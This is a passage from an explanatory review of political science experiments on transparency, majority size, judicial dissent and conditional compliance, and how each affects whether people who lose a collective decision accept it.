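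- As in the webcam version, but in the extract the representatives made demands and threats and focused on getting a deal.

The students rated the closed meeting without reasons as less fair than any of the other four versions. They rated the closed meeting with reasons as fair as the webcam version and the webcam version with hard bargaining. Only the considerate debate seemed fairer to them. *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, a working paper on these experiments, concludes that deciders can gain a good deal of legitimacy by carefully explaining decisions they took behind closed doors. On this evidence, full openness improves on that only if people see something close to an ideal debate.

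The design can't show what an open process achieves by itself, because every open version also included reasons. It compares reasons with reasons plus a webcam, so any effect of the webcam would be on top of the effect of the reasons. De Fine Licht and Naurin also infer that people must like the behaviour they see. That inference would be more convincing if the considerate debate had clearly beaten the bargaining in a direct comparison, but they don't list this among their significant results.

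The students' ratings also measure only the first step towards acceptance (path A), and in the experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues most of a gain in perceived fairness faded at the next step (path B). Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, found a similar pattern in Belgium. They asked citizens and companies about a regulation abolishing plastic in food packaging, and varied whether and how the regulator had consulted interest groups. Consultation made the procedure more acceptable, especially if the regulator had heard both business and citizen groups, but had no direct effect on whether people accepted the regulation. Among people hostile to government regulation, those who accepted the procedure were more willing to accept the result. These people are the likely losers, so this indirect route may matter most where acceptance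 is hardest to get, though the researchers did not randomly assign people's views of the procedure.

### Choices people would rather not see

An open process can also show people things they would prefer not to know. Hospitals and health authorities have limited budgets, so they must constantly choose between patients, but many people find it offensive to compare a treatment with its price. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock call such comparisons *taboo trade-offs*. They argue that people use different rules in different areas of life, such as sharing freely within a family and using prices in a market. Trading something from one area against something from another seems immoral, even when it is unavoidable. Their definition covers only explicit trade-offs, so the same choice may provoke no outrage as long as nobody spells it out.

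De Fine Licht, a political scientist, tested how learning about the way a decision was made affects trust. Participants read newspaper articles about a health authority that stopped funding in vitro fertilisation to pay for more psychiatric care for adolescents. The articles varied in whether doctors or politicians had made the decision, whether a panel of citizens had advised them, and whether the tone was positive or negative. A control group read about the decision but not how it was made. Afterwards, the control group trusted the health care institutions most, even compared with readers of a favourable article about citizens taking part.

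*Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) compared two kinds of policy. Half of the scenarios were about closing a library to fund a non-profit organisation, and the others were about building pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. The 1,032 participants read about a decision made with no transparency, with reasons given afterwards, or through a fully open process. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's (2014) summary for public managers, people who read about the open process accepted the library closure even if they disagreed with it. For the road safety decision, an open process made people more willing to protest than reasons given afterwards did.

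The contrast fits the idea of taboo trade-offs, but a library and a road differ in many other ways. People may care more about roads because they use them daily, or may think they know more about them. With one example of each kind, the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. The evidence also doesn't show that secrecy is best for hard choices. The IBM Center reports that even in these cases some transparency was better than none, whereas in the health experiment silence about the procedure did best. *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box* (de Fine Licht), the dissertation that brought together five of these experiments, concludes that transparency can even have a negative effect in matters of life and death, and that justifying a decision can work as well as more demanding forms of openness, or better.

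People may also react badly to what they see because they misunderstand it. When somebody in Britain proposed installing cameras in operating theatres to record mistakes, surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them if they learned that operations often take place to loud rock music. The music could look careless to an outsider, but a surgeon might use it to stay focused for eight hours.

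Openness can go along with lower trust even when people understand what they see. *Seeing the State* (Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, 2010) compared countries and found that in the more corrupt ones, transparency was associated with less political trust but more civic engagement. A government in such a country that wanted only to keep its citizens' approval would have a reason to avoid openness, although the loss of trust may be warranted and the extra engagement may lead to better government.

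Openness can frustrate people if they have no power to act on what they learn. In experiments by the psychologist Kees van den Bos, people reacted worse to having no say when the researchers explicitly told them they had none. Stacy Ulbig, a political scientist, concluded from American survey data that people react worse to having a say with little influence than to having no say at all. De Fine Licht and Naurin therefore expect openness to backfire if it mainly reminds people how little they can do. The parking resident might feel this frustration if she can watch a recording of the council deciding against her but has no right of appeal.

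### Three Dutch regulators

Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, asked each of 1,546 Dutch adults about one regulator: the financial markets authority, the health care inspectorate or the education inspectorate. Everyone read a short description of the regulator, and a control group read nothing more. The others read that the regulator had caught an institution breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later imposed a sanction. Some of them read only these decisions. Others also read how the regulator had decided on the sanction (for example, by holding hearings), why (to protect vulnerable clients, patients or pupils), or both.

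All respondents then rated how much they trusted the regulator. People who had read about the decisions trusted it more than the control group did. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in trust, and it was not significant for the financial regulator. Overall, giving reasons did not differ significantly from the other forms of openness (p = 0.547). It produced more trust than they did only for the education inspectorate (p = 0.016).

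Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had expected reasons to work best, because people who dislike a decision look hard for flaws in the case for it. The exception for education partly fits this. Respondents thought the school's sanction was a harder decision than the other two, perhaps because a large fine takes money from pupils. If so, reasons help when people doubt a decision but add little when they already approve of it. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results.

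The Dutch results may differ from those of the health care experiment, in which more information reduced trust, because the two experiments used different control groups. De Fine Licht's control group knew about the decision but learned nothing about the procedure. The Dutch control group didn't know about any decision, so its lower trust shows that hearing a regulator had acted at all raised trust. People may have liked reading that it punished someone, since they generally agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance. The fairer comparison is between the Dutch respondents who read only the decisions and those who also read about the process, and their trust was similar. The Dutch experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that seeing how a decision was made builds trust. It also doesn't cover acceptance by losers, since none of the respondents had a stake in the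 sanction. A review of the wider research by Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) likewise concludes that transparency does not necessarily lead to more trust in government.

### Being open and seeming open

In all of these experiments, participants read about openness. Nobody in the German panel looked at any of the proposals, and most of the Swedish students saw none of the conference. The experiments therefore mostly measure the effect of reading that a process was open, and a government that opened its archives could not count on the same response.

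De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* separated the effects of actual transparency from those of cues suggesting it, in an experiment with 1,099 participants. People who thought a political decision had been made transparently also thought the procedure was fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of transparency came largely from cues such as statements from outside sources. Actual transparency affected that impression much less and had no direct effect on acceptance.

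These findings concern different steps between transparency and acceptance, and they are not equally strong. Perceived transparency is only correlated with acceptance, so that finding has the same weakness as path B. The result on actual transparency avoids this problem if participants were randomly assigned to see more or less of the process. De Fine Licht concludes that transparency reforms are unlikely to have much effect on acceptance, because people judge political decisions mostly on other grounds.

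Relying on cues can be reasonable, since hardly anyone has time to read the files, and a resident who trusts her local newspaper can learn from one sentence in it whether the count was open. Juhl and Hilpert make a similar point about members of the European Parliament, who can read documents that most voters never will and raise the alarm if something is wrong. In 2012 the Parliament rejected an international agreement on counterfeiting partly because it had been negotiated in secret. If cues usually come from people who have looked, actual openness matters a great deal, but it works through those few people. An experiment that varies the cue and the actual openness separately deliberately removes this connection, so it can show that readers don't check for themselves, but not that openness is useless in a country with a free press.

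Cues are dangerous when they come from the deciders or their friends. The resident learned nothing from the town's letter about its own fairness because a dishonest town could have sent it too. If real people treat such letters as evidence, officials can win acceptance without opening anything. De Fine Licht and Naurin saw that if procedures seem fairer when they are open, creating the impression of openness is enough to get the benefit. A false accusation of secrecy from a trusted source could also destroy acceptance of a process that anyone could have watched.

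The history of the EU suggests that real transparency reforms don't reliably increase acceptance. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and the French nearly did. In response, the EU started to publish the votes of the Council of Ministers, gave people more access to documents and broadcast some meetings, but referendum defeats and poor opinion polls continued. Nobody knows how the polls would have looked without the reforms, so this is weak evidence, but it matches what de Fine Licht found.

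### What being watched does to a committee

The experiments described so far kept the decision the same whether or not anyone was watching, but real deciders may behave differently when watched. Some of the changes are good. After the US Congress began publishing members' committee votes, attendance at those votes roughly doubled. But people who worry about how they look may also become less willing to admit that they don't know something.

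Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, built a model of this problem and tested it on students in Zurich. Two committee members have to work out the colour of a jar, which is equally likely to be blue or red. Each member has a 25% chance of being well informed and receiving a ball in the jar's true colour. Otherwise they receive a ball drawn from the jar, which is only a weak hint because 11 of its 20 balls have the true colour. The members tell each other which colour they received, chat freely, then vote. The committee chooses red only if both vote for red. An observer learns the true colour and estimates how likely each member is to be well informed. Members are paid only according to that estimate, so a correct decision earns them nothing in itself.

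If the observer sees only the decision, she can't tell the members apart, so both gain when the committee is right. The model predicts that they will share everything honestly and follow whoever is well informed. They can be wrong only when neither is well informed, which happens in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of cases. They are wrong in 45% of those cases, so the overall error rate is about 25%.

If the observer can also follow the discussion, members who change their minds reveal that they are poorly informed, because well-informed members know the answer and never change theirs. A poorly informed member therefore sticks to their own colour even after realising that their colleague probably knows better. Claims to be well informed also become uninformative, because everyone has a reason to make them. Each member votes for the colour they received, which is the true one with probability 0.25 + 0.75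 × 0.55 = 0.66. The committee needs two correct votes to identify a red jar, so it gets a red jar wrong in 1 − 0.66² = 56% of cases. It gets a blue jar wrong only if both members are mistaken, in about 11% of cases. The average error rate is about 34%.

Fehrler and Hughes had 132 students play 20 rounds each, in changing groups of three. They also tried an intermediate arrangement in which the observer saw the members' votes but not their discussion. In the model, members can share information as fully under this arrangement as under secrecy. The last column of the table shows how often the committees would have been wrong if they had shared all their information and used it well. This rate differs slightly between rows because some groups had luckier draws.

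| What the observer saw | Errors, blue jar | Errors, red jar | All errors | Errors with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 24.7% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 24.3% |

Committees that met in secret came within a percentage point of the best possible result, while those whose discussions were visible made nine more errors per hundred decisions than necessary. The overall error rates are about six points apart, with standard errors of about three, so that difference alone is weak evidence. The differences for each colour are much larger and clearly significant.

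False claims in the students' messages may explain this. When the observer saw only the decision, less than 1% of claims to be well informed were false. When she also saw the votes, 8% were false, and when she could follow the chat as well, 51% were. These claims did the most harm when a well-informed member knew that the jar was red and a poorly informed one had received a blue ball. Committees that met in secret always got these cases right, while those with visible discussions got 45% of them wrong, compared with the 100% that the model had predicted. Many students told the truth even when lying would have earned them more, perhaps because they disliked lying.

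Publishing only the votes also did harm that was not part of the model's most optimistic prediction. Well-informed members told their colleague the wrong colour in 19% of cases, although the discussion was private. If the colleague then voted wrongly, they could look better by comparison. This matters for the many institutions that publish votes but keep discussions confidential. However, the students were strangers with no reason to care about each other or the jar, while members of a real committee usually care about the decision as well as how they look.

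Openness had some advantages for the observer. She earned three points for a correct decision on a blue jar and only one on a red jar, and watched committees made fewer mistakes about blue jars. As a result, observers earned slightly more from the decisions when they could see the votes or the discussion, although the difference was not significant. They could also better tell well-informed members from the others. When they saw everything, they put the chance that a member was well informed at 61% on average for members who were and 29% for those who were not, compared with 54% and 37% under secrecy. Fehrler and Hughes assume that the observer gets no benefit from knowing who is competent, but voters deciding whom to re-elect do benefit.

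Evidence from real committees is harder to interpret. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, began publishing records of its discussions in the 1990s. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent in meetings afterwards. Otto Swank and colleagues used the same data to support a different model of why members behave as they do, and Juhl and Hilpert cite later work by Stephen Hansen and colleagues as a counterweight. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee at the time, had warned that members would settle matters one to one beforehand and then read out prepared positions in the meeting. The EU's Council of Ministers may have reacted similarly. Since it began publishing its votes in 1995, ministers have cast almost no recorded votes against a proposal, and de Fine Licht and Naurin suspect that this agreement is partly a façade.

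Giving reasons afterwards might avoid much of this harm. Fehrler and Hughes didn't test this, but in their model members share information honestly as long as the observer can't tell who said what. A joint statement of reasons need not reveal that. The Swedish students thought such statements made a private meeting about as fair as one they could watch. But a statement of reasons gives the parking resident no better grounds for trust than the town's letter did, because officials who had rigged the vote could write one too. An outsider who attended the meeting or checked the count, and reported only whether the officials had followed the rules, could give her better grounds without exposing individual members.

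## Majority size, dissent and unanimity

Suppose the town publishes its count after all, and an observer the resident trusts confirms that 600 people voted to keep the parking fee and 400 voted to abolish it. She lost, but she can learn more than that from the numbers. More people disagree with her than agree, which might make her wonder whether she has missed something. The verdict is also fairly certain, because a few late ballots could not have closed a gap of 200 votes. The town also evidently allowed disagreement, since the published count includes 400 votes against the fee.

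These inferences can conflict. A count of 990 to 10 would be much stronger evidence that the town disagrees with her, but it might also make her suspect that people were afraid to vote as they wished. If five councillors had decided instead and split three to two, she would know that somebody took her side, but also that a single councillor could have changed the result. She could not tell from either count why people voted as they did.

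### How large a majority, and of whom

After Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, narrowly won a constitutional referendum in 2017, he compared it to a football match, which a team wins whether the score is 1–0 or 5–0. Arnesen, a Norwegian political scientist, cites the comparison and disagrees with it. In *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019), Arnesen and three colleagues tested how much the size of the majority matters to Norwegians.

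The researchers used a *conjoint experiment*, a vignette study that varies several features of a case randomly and independently. The case was a referendum on EU membership, and the features were turnout, majority size and result. Because the other features are mixed in the same way at every level of turnout, the researchers can measure the effect of turnout by comparing everyone who read about a high turnout with everyone who read about a low one. Respondents said whether the government should follow the result, which is a judgement about the referendum's authority and therefore closer to perceived legitimacy than to decision acceptance.

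Most Norwegians thought that governments should generally follow such referendums. But the share who wanted the government to follow a particular result ranged from nearly everyone to a quarter, depending on the three features. Losers were much less likely than winners to want the result followed, whatever the turnout or majority, and according to Arnesen they also needed a larger majority to want this.

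*The Status Quo Bias in Referendums* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment in France, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. *By What Authority*, a conference paper on the same surveys, explains that some respondents gave their opinion before learning any of the referendum's features, which shows how people judge a referendum in the abstract. The researchers' regression tables, in a chapter called *CAMCE's*, put that baseline at 75%. The table below gives the percentages that the same regression, based on 15,887 answers, predicts for four kinds of referendum.

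| Turnout | Majority | Share of the electorate behind the result | Winners who want it followed | Losers who want it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 59.5% | 90% | 72% |
| 85% | 51% | 43.4% | 86% | 68% |
| 35% | 70% | 24.5% | 72% | 49% |
| 35% | 51% | 17.9% | 68% | 45% |

Turnout mattered much more than the margin. Cutting turnout from 85% to 35% lowered support by 18 points among winners and 24 among losers, while cutting the majority from 70% to 51% lowered it by about four points in both groups. The researchers varied turnout over a wider range, but its effect per percentage point was also larger. Losers were less supportive, as expected, but they reacted to the margin about as much as winners did, so these data don't confirm that losers give it more weight.

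Turnout of half the electorate seems to be an important threshold. Among respondents who didn't know which side had won, support was about 10 points lower when turnout was 53% instead of 85%. It fell by almost as much again (8.5 points) when turnout dropped only six points further, to 47%.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Ballot*, extended the research to seven countries and again found that margin and turnout affect legitimacy, in a pattern that was consistent across countries. They also point to people's worry about "false majorities", presumably majorities of those who voted that might not be majorities of everyone who could have. This worry is reasonable but can't fully explain why turnout matters so much. Overturning a 70% win on a 35% turnout would take opposition from at least 61% of the non-voters, compared with 56% for a 51% win on an 85% turnout. Yet respondents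 were more willing to follow the narrow win on a high turnout. They seem to care how many people took part, or how many actively backed the result, as well as what the non-voters would have done.

Among people who learned only whether their side had won, 87% of winners and 71% of losers wanted the government to follow the result, compared with the baseline of 75%. Most of the gap therefore came from increased support among winners, since losing reduced support by only about four points.

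Arnesen, in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, reports that people also need more convincing to accept a change they didn't want than to accept an unwanted decision to keep things as they are. The change would be joining the EU in Norway and Iceland but leaving it in the four member states, so this *status quo bias* is probably not just about the EU. On this evidence, the parking resident, who lost when the town kept the fee, should be easier to reconcile to the result than her neighbour would have been if the town had abolished it.

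Arnesen suggests that large majorities persuade people because those who are unsure use majority opinion as a shortcut to a view of their own, and because holding out against a large majority is socially uncomfortable. A large majority on a high turnout is also better evidence of what the whole community wants, which losers may care about even when the decision leaves them worse off. It may also lead them to expect that others will comply, which is a separate reason to comply themselves.

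### Whether judges should show that they disagree

For more than four decades, the Supreme Court of Norway resisted proposals in parliament to publish its judges' individual opinions because it feared for its reputation. It began publishing them in 1863, but some European constitutional courts still forbid judges to publish dissents. Supporters of secrecy argue that a visible split makes the law look uncertain or makes the judges look like politicians. Others argue that published dissents let people who lose see that a judge understood their side.

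Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether unanimity increases public support for court decisions, according to the review of American work in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019). James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott gave people mock newspaper articles about US Supreme Court rulings, some unanimous and others decided by the smallest possible majority. Unanimity raised support on every issue, even among people who disagreed with the ruling.

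Michael Salamone compared unanimous rulings with rulings decided eight to one and five to four. People who liked a ruling didn't care how the judges had split. People who disliked a ruling on contract disputes accepted it more readily if the judges were unanimous or nearly so, but those who disliked a ruling on privacy at work accepted it more readily if at least one judge had dissented.

Salamone argues that people defer to experts on matters they have never thought about, so agreement among the experts increases acceptance. On matters they care about moderately, they look for signs of a fair hearing, such as a dissent. On the most heated issues, their opinions should be too firm for agreement or dissent to make a difference.

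Bentsen tested these ideas on 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian panel in late 2016. Participants first gave their views on three issues and later read an invented Supreme Court ruling on each:

- whether immigrant children may stay in Norway if the state deports their parents, who live there illegally
- whether employers may read the messages on phones they provide
- whether neighbours in a dispute must try mediation before they go to court

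The direction of each ruling varied at random. Some participants read that the judges had been unanimous, others that they had split three to two, and the rest read nothing about the vote. Unanimity had no significant effect on acceptance of any ruling. Compared with saying nothing, the split raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by nine percentage points. It raised acceptance of the other two by about four points, but those increases were not significant. Whether participants wanted the outcome mattered far more. Opponents were less accepting than supporters by 53 points on asylum, 61 on phones and 68 on neighbours.

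The asylum result compares reporting a split decision with saying nothing about the vote, so it doesn't show that a divided court does better than a united one. Unanimity also added five points on that issue. On the regression's scale, the effect is 0.40 for the split and 0.24 for unanimity, each with a standard error of 0.16, so the difference could easily be chance. Bentsen also made six such comparisons, and a strict correction for that number would leave the one significant result just short of significance. The safer conclusion is that a published dissent did the court no harm.

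Bentsen concludes, contrary to Salamone, that dissent raised acceptance among both supporters and opponents, but the estimates leave room for doubt. Among supporters of the asylum ruling, unanimous and split decisions both raised acceptance by about 0.5 on the regression's scale. Among opponents, a split decision raised it by 0.44 and a unanimous one lowered it by 0.06. This looks more like Salamone's pattern, but the errors are too large to be sure.

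Differences in question wording may also explain part of the disagreement. American researchers usually ask whether people accept a ruling as final or think someone should try to change it. Bentsen instead asked Norwegians how acceptable the decision was, because colleagues doubted that Norwegians would see any way to challenge their Supreme Court. A person could find a ruling unacceptable and still not want to challenge it.

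### When a dissent might help

The Norwegian experiment didn't measure perceived fairness, so it can't confirm that dissent works by showing that the court heard the other side. Someone on the losing side might accept a three-to-two ruling more readily for other reasons. She may feel that the dissenters made her opinion respectable, or hope that the court will change its mind when one of the majority retires. Neither reason applies to people who like the ruling, so firm evidence that dissent also makes them more accepting of it would favour the fairness explanation.

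If the explanation is right, it probably holds only where people expect disagreement. Bentsen suggests this as one reason dissent helped on asylum, the issue on which opinions should have been hardest to move. Norwegians were almost evenly divided on it, with 39% for letting the children stay and 44% against, so they may have expected the judges to be divided too. By contrast, 91% wanted neighbours to try mediation first, and few people would expect a dissent on that. Bentsen also suggests that asylum is less heated in Norway than abortion or gay marriage in the United States, and so belongs with Salamone's moderately important issues. Bentsen proposed both explanations after seeing the results.

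The kind of division may also matter. In an earlier American experiment by James Gibson and colleagues, participants read about a fictional ruling on the Florida ballots of the 2000 presidential election. Some read that the judges were deeply divided along party lines, and others that the judges agreed. This made little difference to acceptance. A party-line vote may do little to show that judges weighed both sides, but the experiment had no group that read about an ordinary, non-partisan dissent for comparison.

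Outside experiments, people mostly hear about dissent from journalists. Salamone's dissertation, *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, found that a split on the US Supreme Court attracts press coverage in itself and that narrower majorities get more critical coverage. Participants who read one neutral sentence about a split vote don't see that criticism, so the experiments may overstate how much dissent helps a real court. The dissertation also found no effect of dissent in lower courts.

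Unanimity seems to raise support most among people who trust the institution. In *The responsive public*, Mikulaschek (2022) asked Austrians and Germans about EU aid for economies hit by the pandemic and about moving refugees between member states. Some read that the Council of the EU had endorsed the policy, either unanimously or despite open dissent. Endorsement raised support by two to seven percentage points, and by more than twice as much among people who trusted the EU. Unanimous endorsements tended to raise support more than divided ones.

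Mikulaschek measured whether people came to favour the policy, which is different from losers' consent. An opponent who hears that every government agreed may change her mind and no longer be on the losing side. Someone who remains opposed gains nothing from unanimity and may take some comfort from a dissent. Both effects could occur at once, and an average over all respondents would combine them.

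### Voting for an outcome one did not want

Whether losers accept a decision may depend on their own vote as well as everyone else's. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018) studied this in *Beyond Outcomes* with 90 students at the University of Cyprus, in groups of three. Each group had to choose a point on a line from 1 to 100, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's choice and their own starting point on the line.

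Half the students used a *simple mean* rule, in which each student names a number and the average wins. The others used *median approval*, in which each student approves an interval, every number in it gets one vote, and the median of all the votes wins.

In theory the two rules lead to the same outcome. Take three members who start at 10, 40 and 90, and let the line begin at 0 for simplicity. Under the simple mean, the member at 10 names 0 to drag the average down, and the member at 90 names 100 to pull it up. The member at 40 can then get exactly what she wants by naming 20:

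(0 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 40

Under median approval, the members do best by approving 0 to 40, 0 to 60 and 40 to 100. That makes 40 + 60 + 60 = 160 votes, with 80 on either side of 40, so 40 wins again. All three members have now approved 40, whereas under the simple mean nobody named it, including the member who wanted it.

The students played 20 rounds, and the two rules produced very similar outcomes. About 80% of the intervals under median approval included the winning number, while votes under the simple mean were on average a third of the line's length away from it.

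The students then entered a stage they had not known about when they voted. They saw each earlier decision again and could propose a replacement, and the computer picked one group member's proposal at random. Proposing their own starting point was the most profitable option, and students did so in 65% of cases after the simple mean but in only 41% after median approval.

Otherwise they mostly proposed something between their starting point and the old decision. In the researchers' regression, the old decision had a weight of about 0.26 after median approval and 0.09 after the simple mean. The member at 90 would therefore propose about 77 after median approval and 85 after the simple mean, giving up 13 points instead of 5 if the computer picked her proposal. Fifteen points were worth one euro, so the sacrifice was small, but unlike a survey answer it cost real money.

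The difference between the rules disappeared once Louis and colleagues accounted for how close each student's own vote had been to the outcome. How far the other members had agreed with the outcome had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that people like to be consistent with their earlier votes. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the rule, because they randomly assigned the rules but not how close students' votes were to the outcome. Students who voted close to it may also have been more cooperative to begin with. One voter can also shift a mean more easily than a median, so members of groups using the simple mean pulled the result back and forth more.

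The agreement of others made no difference here, although turnout and majorities matter in referendums. This may be because the students knew that their starting points were arbitrary, so a majority on the other side could not suggest that they were mistaken, whereas a majority in a referendum on the EU could.

### Consensus reached, reported and manufactured

A group has *reached* consensus if its members came to agree. It has *reported* consensus if it tells the public that they agree. The consensus is *manufactured* if members who still object keep quiet, or if the group hides their objections. People outside the group see only the report, so they can't easily tell whether the consensus was reached or manufactured.

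The survey experiments on courts and on the Council of the EU used fictitious rulings and varied only what participants were told about them. They show how people react to announced unanimity, and people would presumably react the same way if the judges had secretly disagreed. None of these experiments tested how people react when someone exposes such disagreement. The referendum experiments also varied reported counts, and the largest majority in the six-country tables was 70%, so they can't show whether a 97% majority would impress losers or make them suspicious.

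The Cypriot students actually voted for the outcomes, so that experiment comes closer to a consensus that people reached themselves. But the student at 90 approved 40 only because it was at the end of the interval that served her best, and she still wanted 90. A procedure can thus make people more committed to a decision without bringing their wishes closer together. Louis and colleagues recommend such rules to anyone who wants collective decisions to last, but an organiser could also use them to make a bad decision last.

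A single unanimous decision gives an outsider hardly any evidence that a group is hiding its disagreements, but a long unbroken run of them on hard cases does give such evidence. About one in five rulings of the Norwegian Supreme Court has a dissent. If a court disagreed that often, and its cases were independent and equally contentious, it would issue ten unanimous rulings in a row about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power) and twenty in a row about 1% of the time.

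How often judges dissent depends partly on how difficult their cases are. Dissent in Norway rose to a record 29% in 1999, mainly because a 1995 reform let the court choose almost all of its criminal cases, and it chose those that would develop the law. A court that has to hear many routine appeals could be unanimous for years without suppressing any disagreement. Routine cases are a less convincing explanation for the almost unbroken unanimity of the Council of the EU, where ministers negotiate over money and refugees. Mikulaschek points out that if unanimity wins public support, governments have a reason to seek it. They can do that by compromising until everyone agrees, or by persuading dissenters to keep their objections off the record.

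## Complying on condition that others do

The parking resident now knows that 600 people outvoted 400 and trusts the count, but she still thinks the fee, due in January, is wrong. She might pay to avoid the fine, or because she thinks the town had the right to decide. She might also pay because nearly everyone else does, and stop if she found out that half her street had not bought a permit. *Conditional compliance* is willingness to comply that depends on a condition such as a fair process, adequate reasons or other people's compliance.

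The political scientist Margaret Levi developed a theory of conditional compliance from studies of taxation and military conscription. In both, a government asks people to give up something valuable for a purpose that one person's refusal would not defeat. Levi argues that people go along with a policy they would rather not have if they trust the government to act fairly and keep its word, and if they are confident that other citizens are doing their share. She calls this *contingent consent*. A taxpayer who trusts the government may still cheat if she thinks everybody else does, because she doesn't want to be the only one paying. Penalties deter cheats and also reassure willing payers that others can't easily avoid paying.

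Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, used survey data from a wide range of African countries to study the part of the theory that concerns government. Trustworthy government and fair procedures were associated with people's willingness to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The data are correlational and record attitudes. Because both conditions concern the authorities, the findings don't show whether people also need confidence in their fellow citizens.

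### Agreeing with a result and following it

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, people who follow a norm prefer to do so if they expect enough others to follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and think that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a *normative expectation*). They may lose that preference if either expectation disappears. A norm can therefore exist in a town where hardly anyone follows it, because people know the rule and would follow it if they thought others would.

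The resident can keep her personal belief that the fee should have gone and still follow the norm "here we pay what the vote decided." Every permit holder in town could privately oppose the fee and still pay it, because each thinks that the others pay and expect the same of her. A town full of people who like the fee could also fail to pay it because they think nobody else does.

A better argument for the fee might change the resident's belief, but credible evidence that 95% of permit holders paid last year would affect what she expects of others. *Decision acceptance* could depend on either the belief or the expectation, so high acceptance in a survey doesn't show how people would react to news that others were refusing.

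People can also have more than one reason to comply with the same authority. *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority* used data from a randomised trial of fair policing and found that compliance was related both to feeling a duty to obey and to believing that the institution was just and moral. Someone who thinks a particular decision is wrong may still feel a duty to obey it.

### Ten people and one changed threshold

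In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how conditional choices add up, using the example of a riot. The model applies equally well to compliance. Suppose ten people are asked to pay a fee, and each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must pay before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 pays whatever the others do. The person with threshold 1 sees one payer and pays, the person with threshold 2 sees two and pays, and so on until all ten have paid.

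If the 1 becomes a 2, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person pays, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to pay, so only one person in ten complies.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey would show the two groups to be almost equally willing to comply. An observer who saw only their behaviour, however, might conclude that one was law-abiding and the other rebellious. Everyone in the second group could also comply. If all ten somehow started out paying, each would see nine others paying, which is enough even for the person with threshold 9, and nobody would have a reason to stop.

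Conditional pledges could get all ten people to pay. Each person gives a clerk a sealed pledge, such as "I will pay if at least two others do." The clerk looks for the largest group whose conditions can all be met at once and announces that it includes all ten, so nobody has to pay before knowing that enough others will. Crowdfunding sites use a similar idea when they charge backers only if the pledges reach a target.

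The pledges have to be binding, or at least believable. If the person with threshold 0 backs out after the announcement, nine payers remain, and the person with threshold 9 sees only eight others and stops. The person with threshold 8 then sees only seven others and stops too, and so on until nobody pays.

A visible count of refusals could do similar damage. If the original ten are all paying and the person with threshold 5 publicly refuses, the people with thresholds 9, 8, 7 and 6 stop in turn, leaving five payers. If the refusal had stayed private, the other nine would have kept paying, wrongly believing that everyone was. A town that keeps refusals quiet may therefore get more compliance than one that publishes them, but it does so by leaving people with a false belief about whether others comply, which is what they care about.

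Publishing a count can also raise compliance if people are too pessimistic about others. If each of the original ten believes that only three others pay, the four people with thresholds 0 to 3 will pay. Once the town publishes the true figure of four, the person with threshold 4 joins, then the next, until all ten are paying. Whether publication raises or lowers compliance depends on what people believed before. In a town of thousands, one person changing their mind will rarely matter this much, but a gap in the thresholds can still stop compliance from spreading. Real people also care who is refusing and why, which a count doesn't show.

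### Following a rule after a corrupt vote

*Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022) tested whether people comply less when they distrust a vote. Each online session had 100 participants and 500 lottery tickets, one of which would win £100. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get ten tickets each and the rest none. Before learning which half they were in, all of them decided whether, if they got tickets, they would give three to someone without any. There was no rule at this stage, and 61% chose to give.

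Participants then voted on a code of conduct for the whole session, either "everybody should give" or "everybody should not give". After voting, they learned how their votes would count:

- In the ordinary election, the majority decided.
- In the second group, a vote counted only if the voter paid 20 pence.
- In the third, voters could earn 20 pence by letting the organisers reverse their vote.
- In the fourth, only votes from people with a household income above £40,000 counted.

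Everyone then decided again whether to give, once in case the first code won and once in case the second did. Choices were anonymous, and there was no penalty for ignoring the code. Each group had 100 people. The compliance figures below are adjusted for earlier differences in how the groups voted and behaved.

| How votes counted | Votes lost or reversed | Followed "give" | Followed "don't give" |
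|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | 0% | 85% | 70% |
| Voters had to pay | 35% | 75% | 60% |
| Voters could sell their vote | 39% | 73% | 68% |
| Poorer voters excluded | 50% | 76% | 76% |

A clean election of the "give" rule raised giving by 24 percentage points. The three corrupt elections together cut compliance by 11 points (p = 0.008), nearly half of that gain. Compliance fell by about as much when the researchers imposed the rule without an election, so corrupt elections did no better than having no election. In both cases, the rule still raised giving by about half as much as it did after a clean election.

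Almost all of the drop in compliance came from people who had not wanted to give. After a clean election, 66% of them followed the "give" rule, compared with about 43% after a corrupt one. These are the people whom a vote has to persuade to comply, so the result is directly relevant to *losers' consent*, although some of them had voted for the rule.

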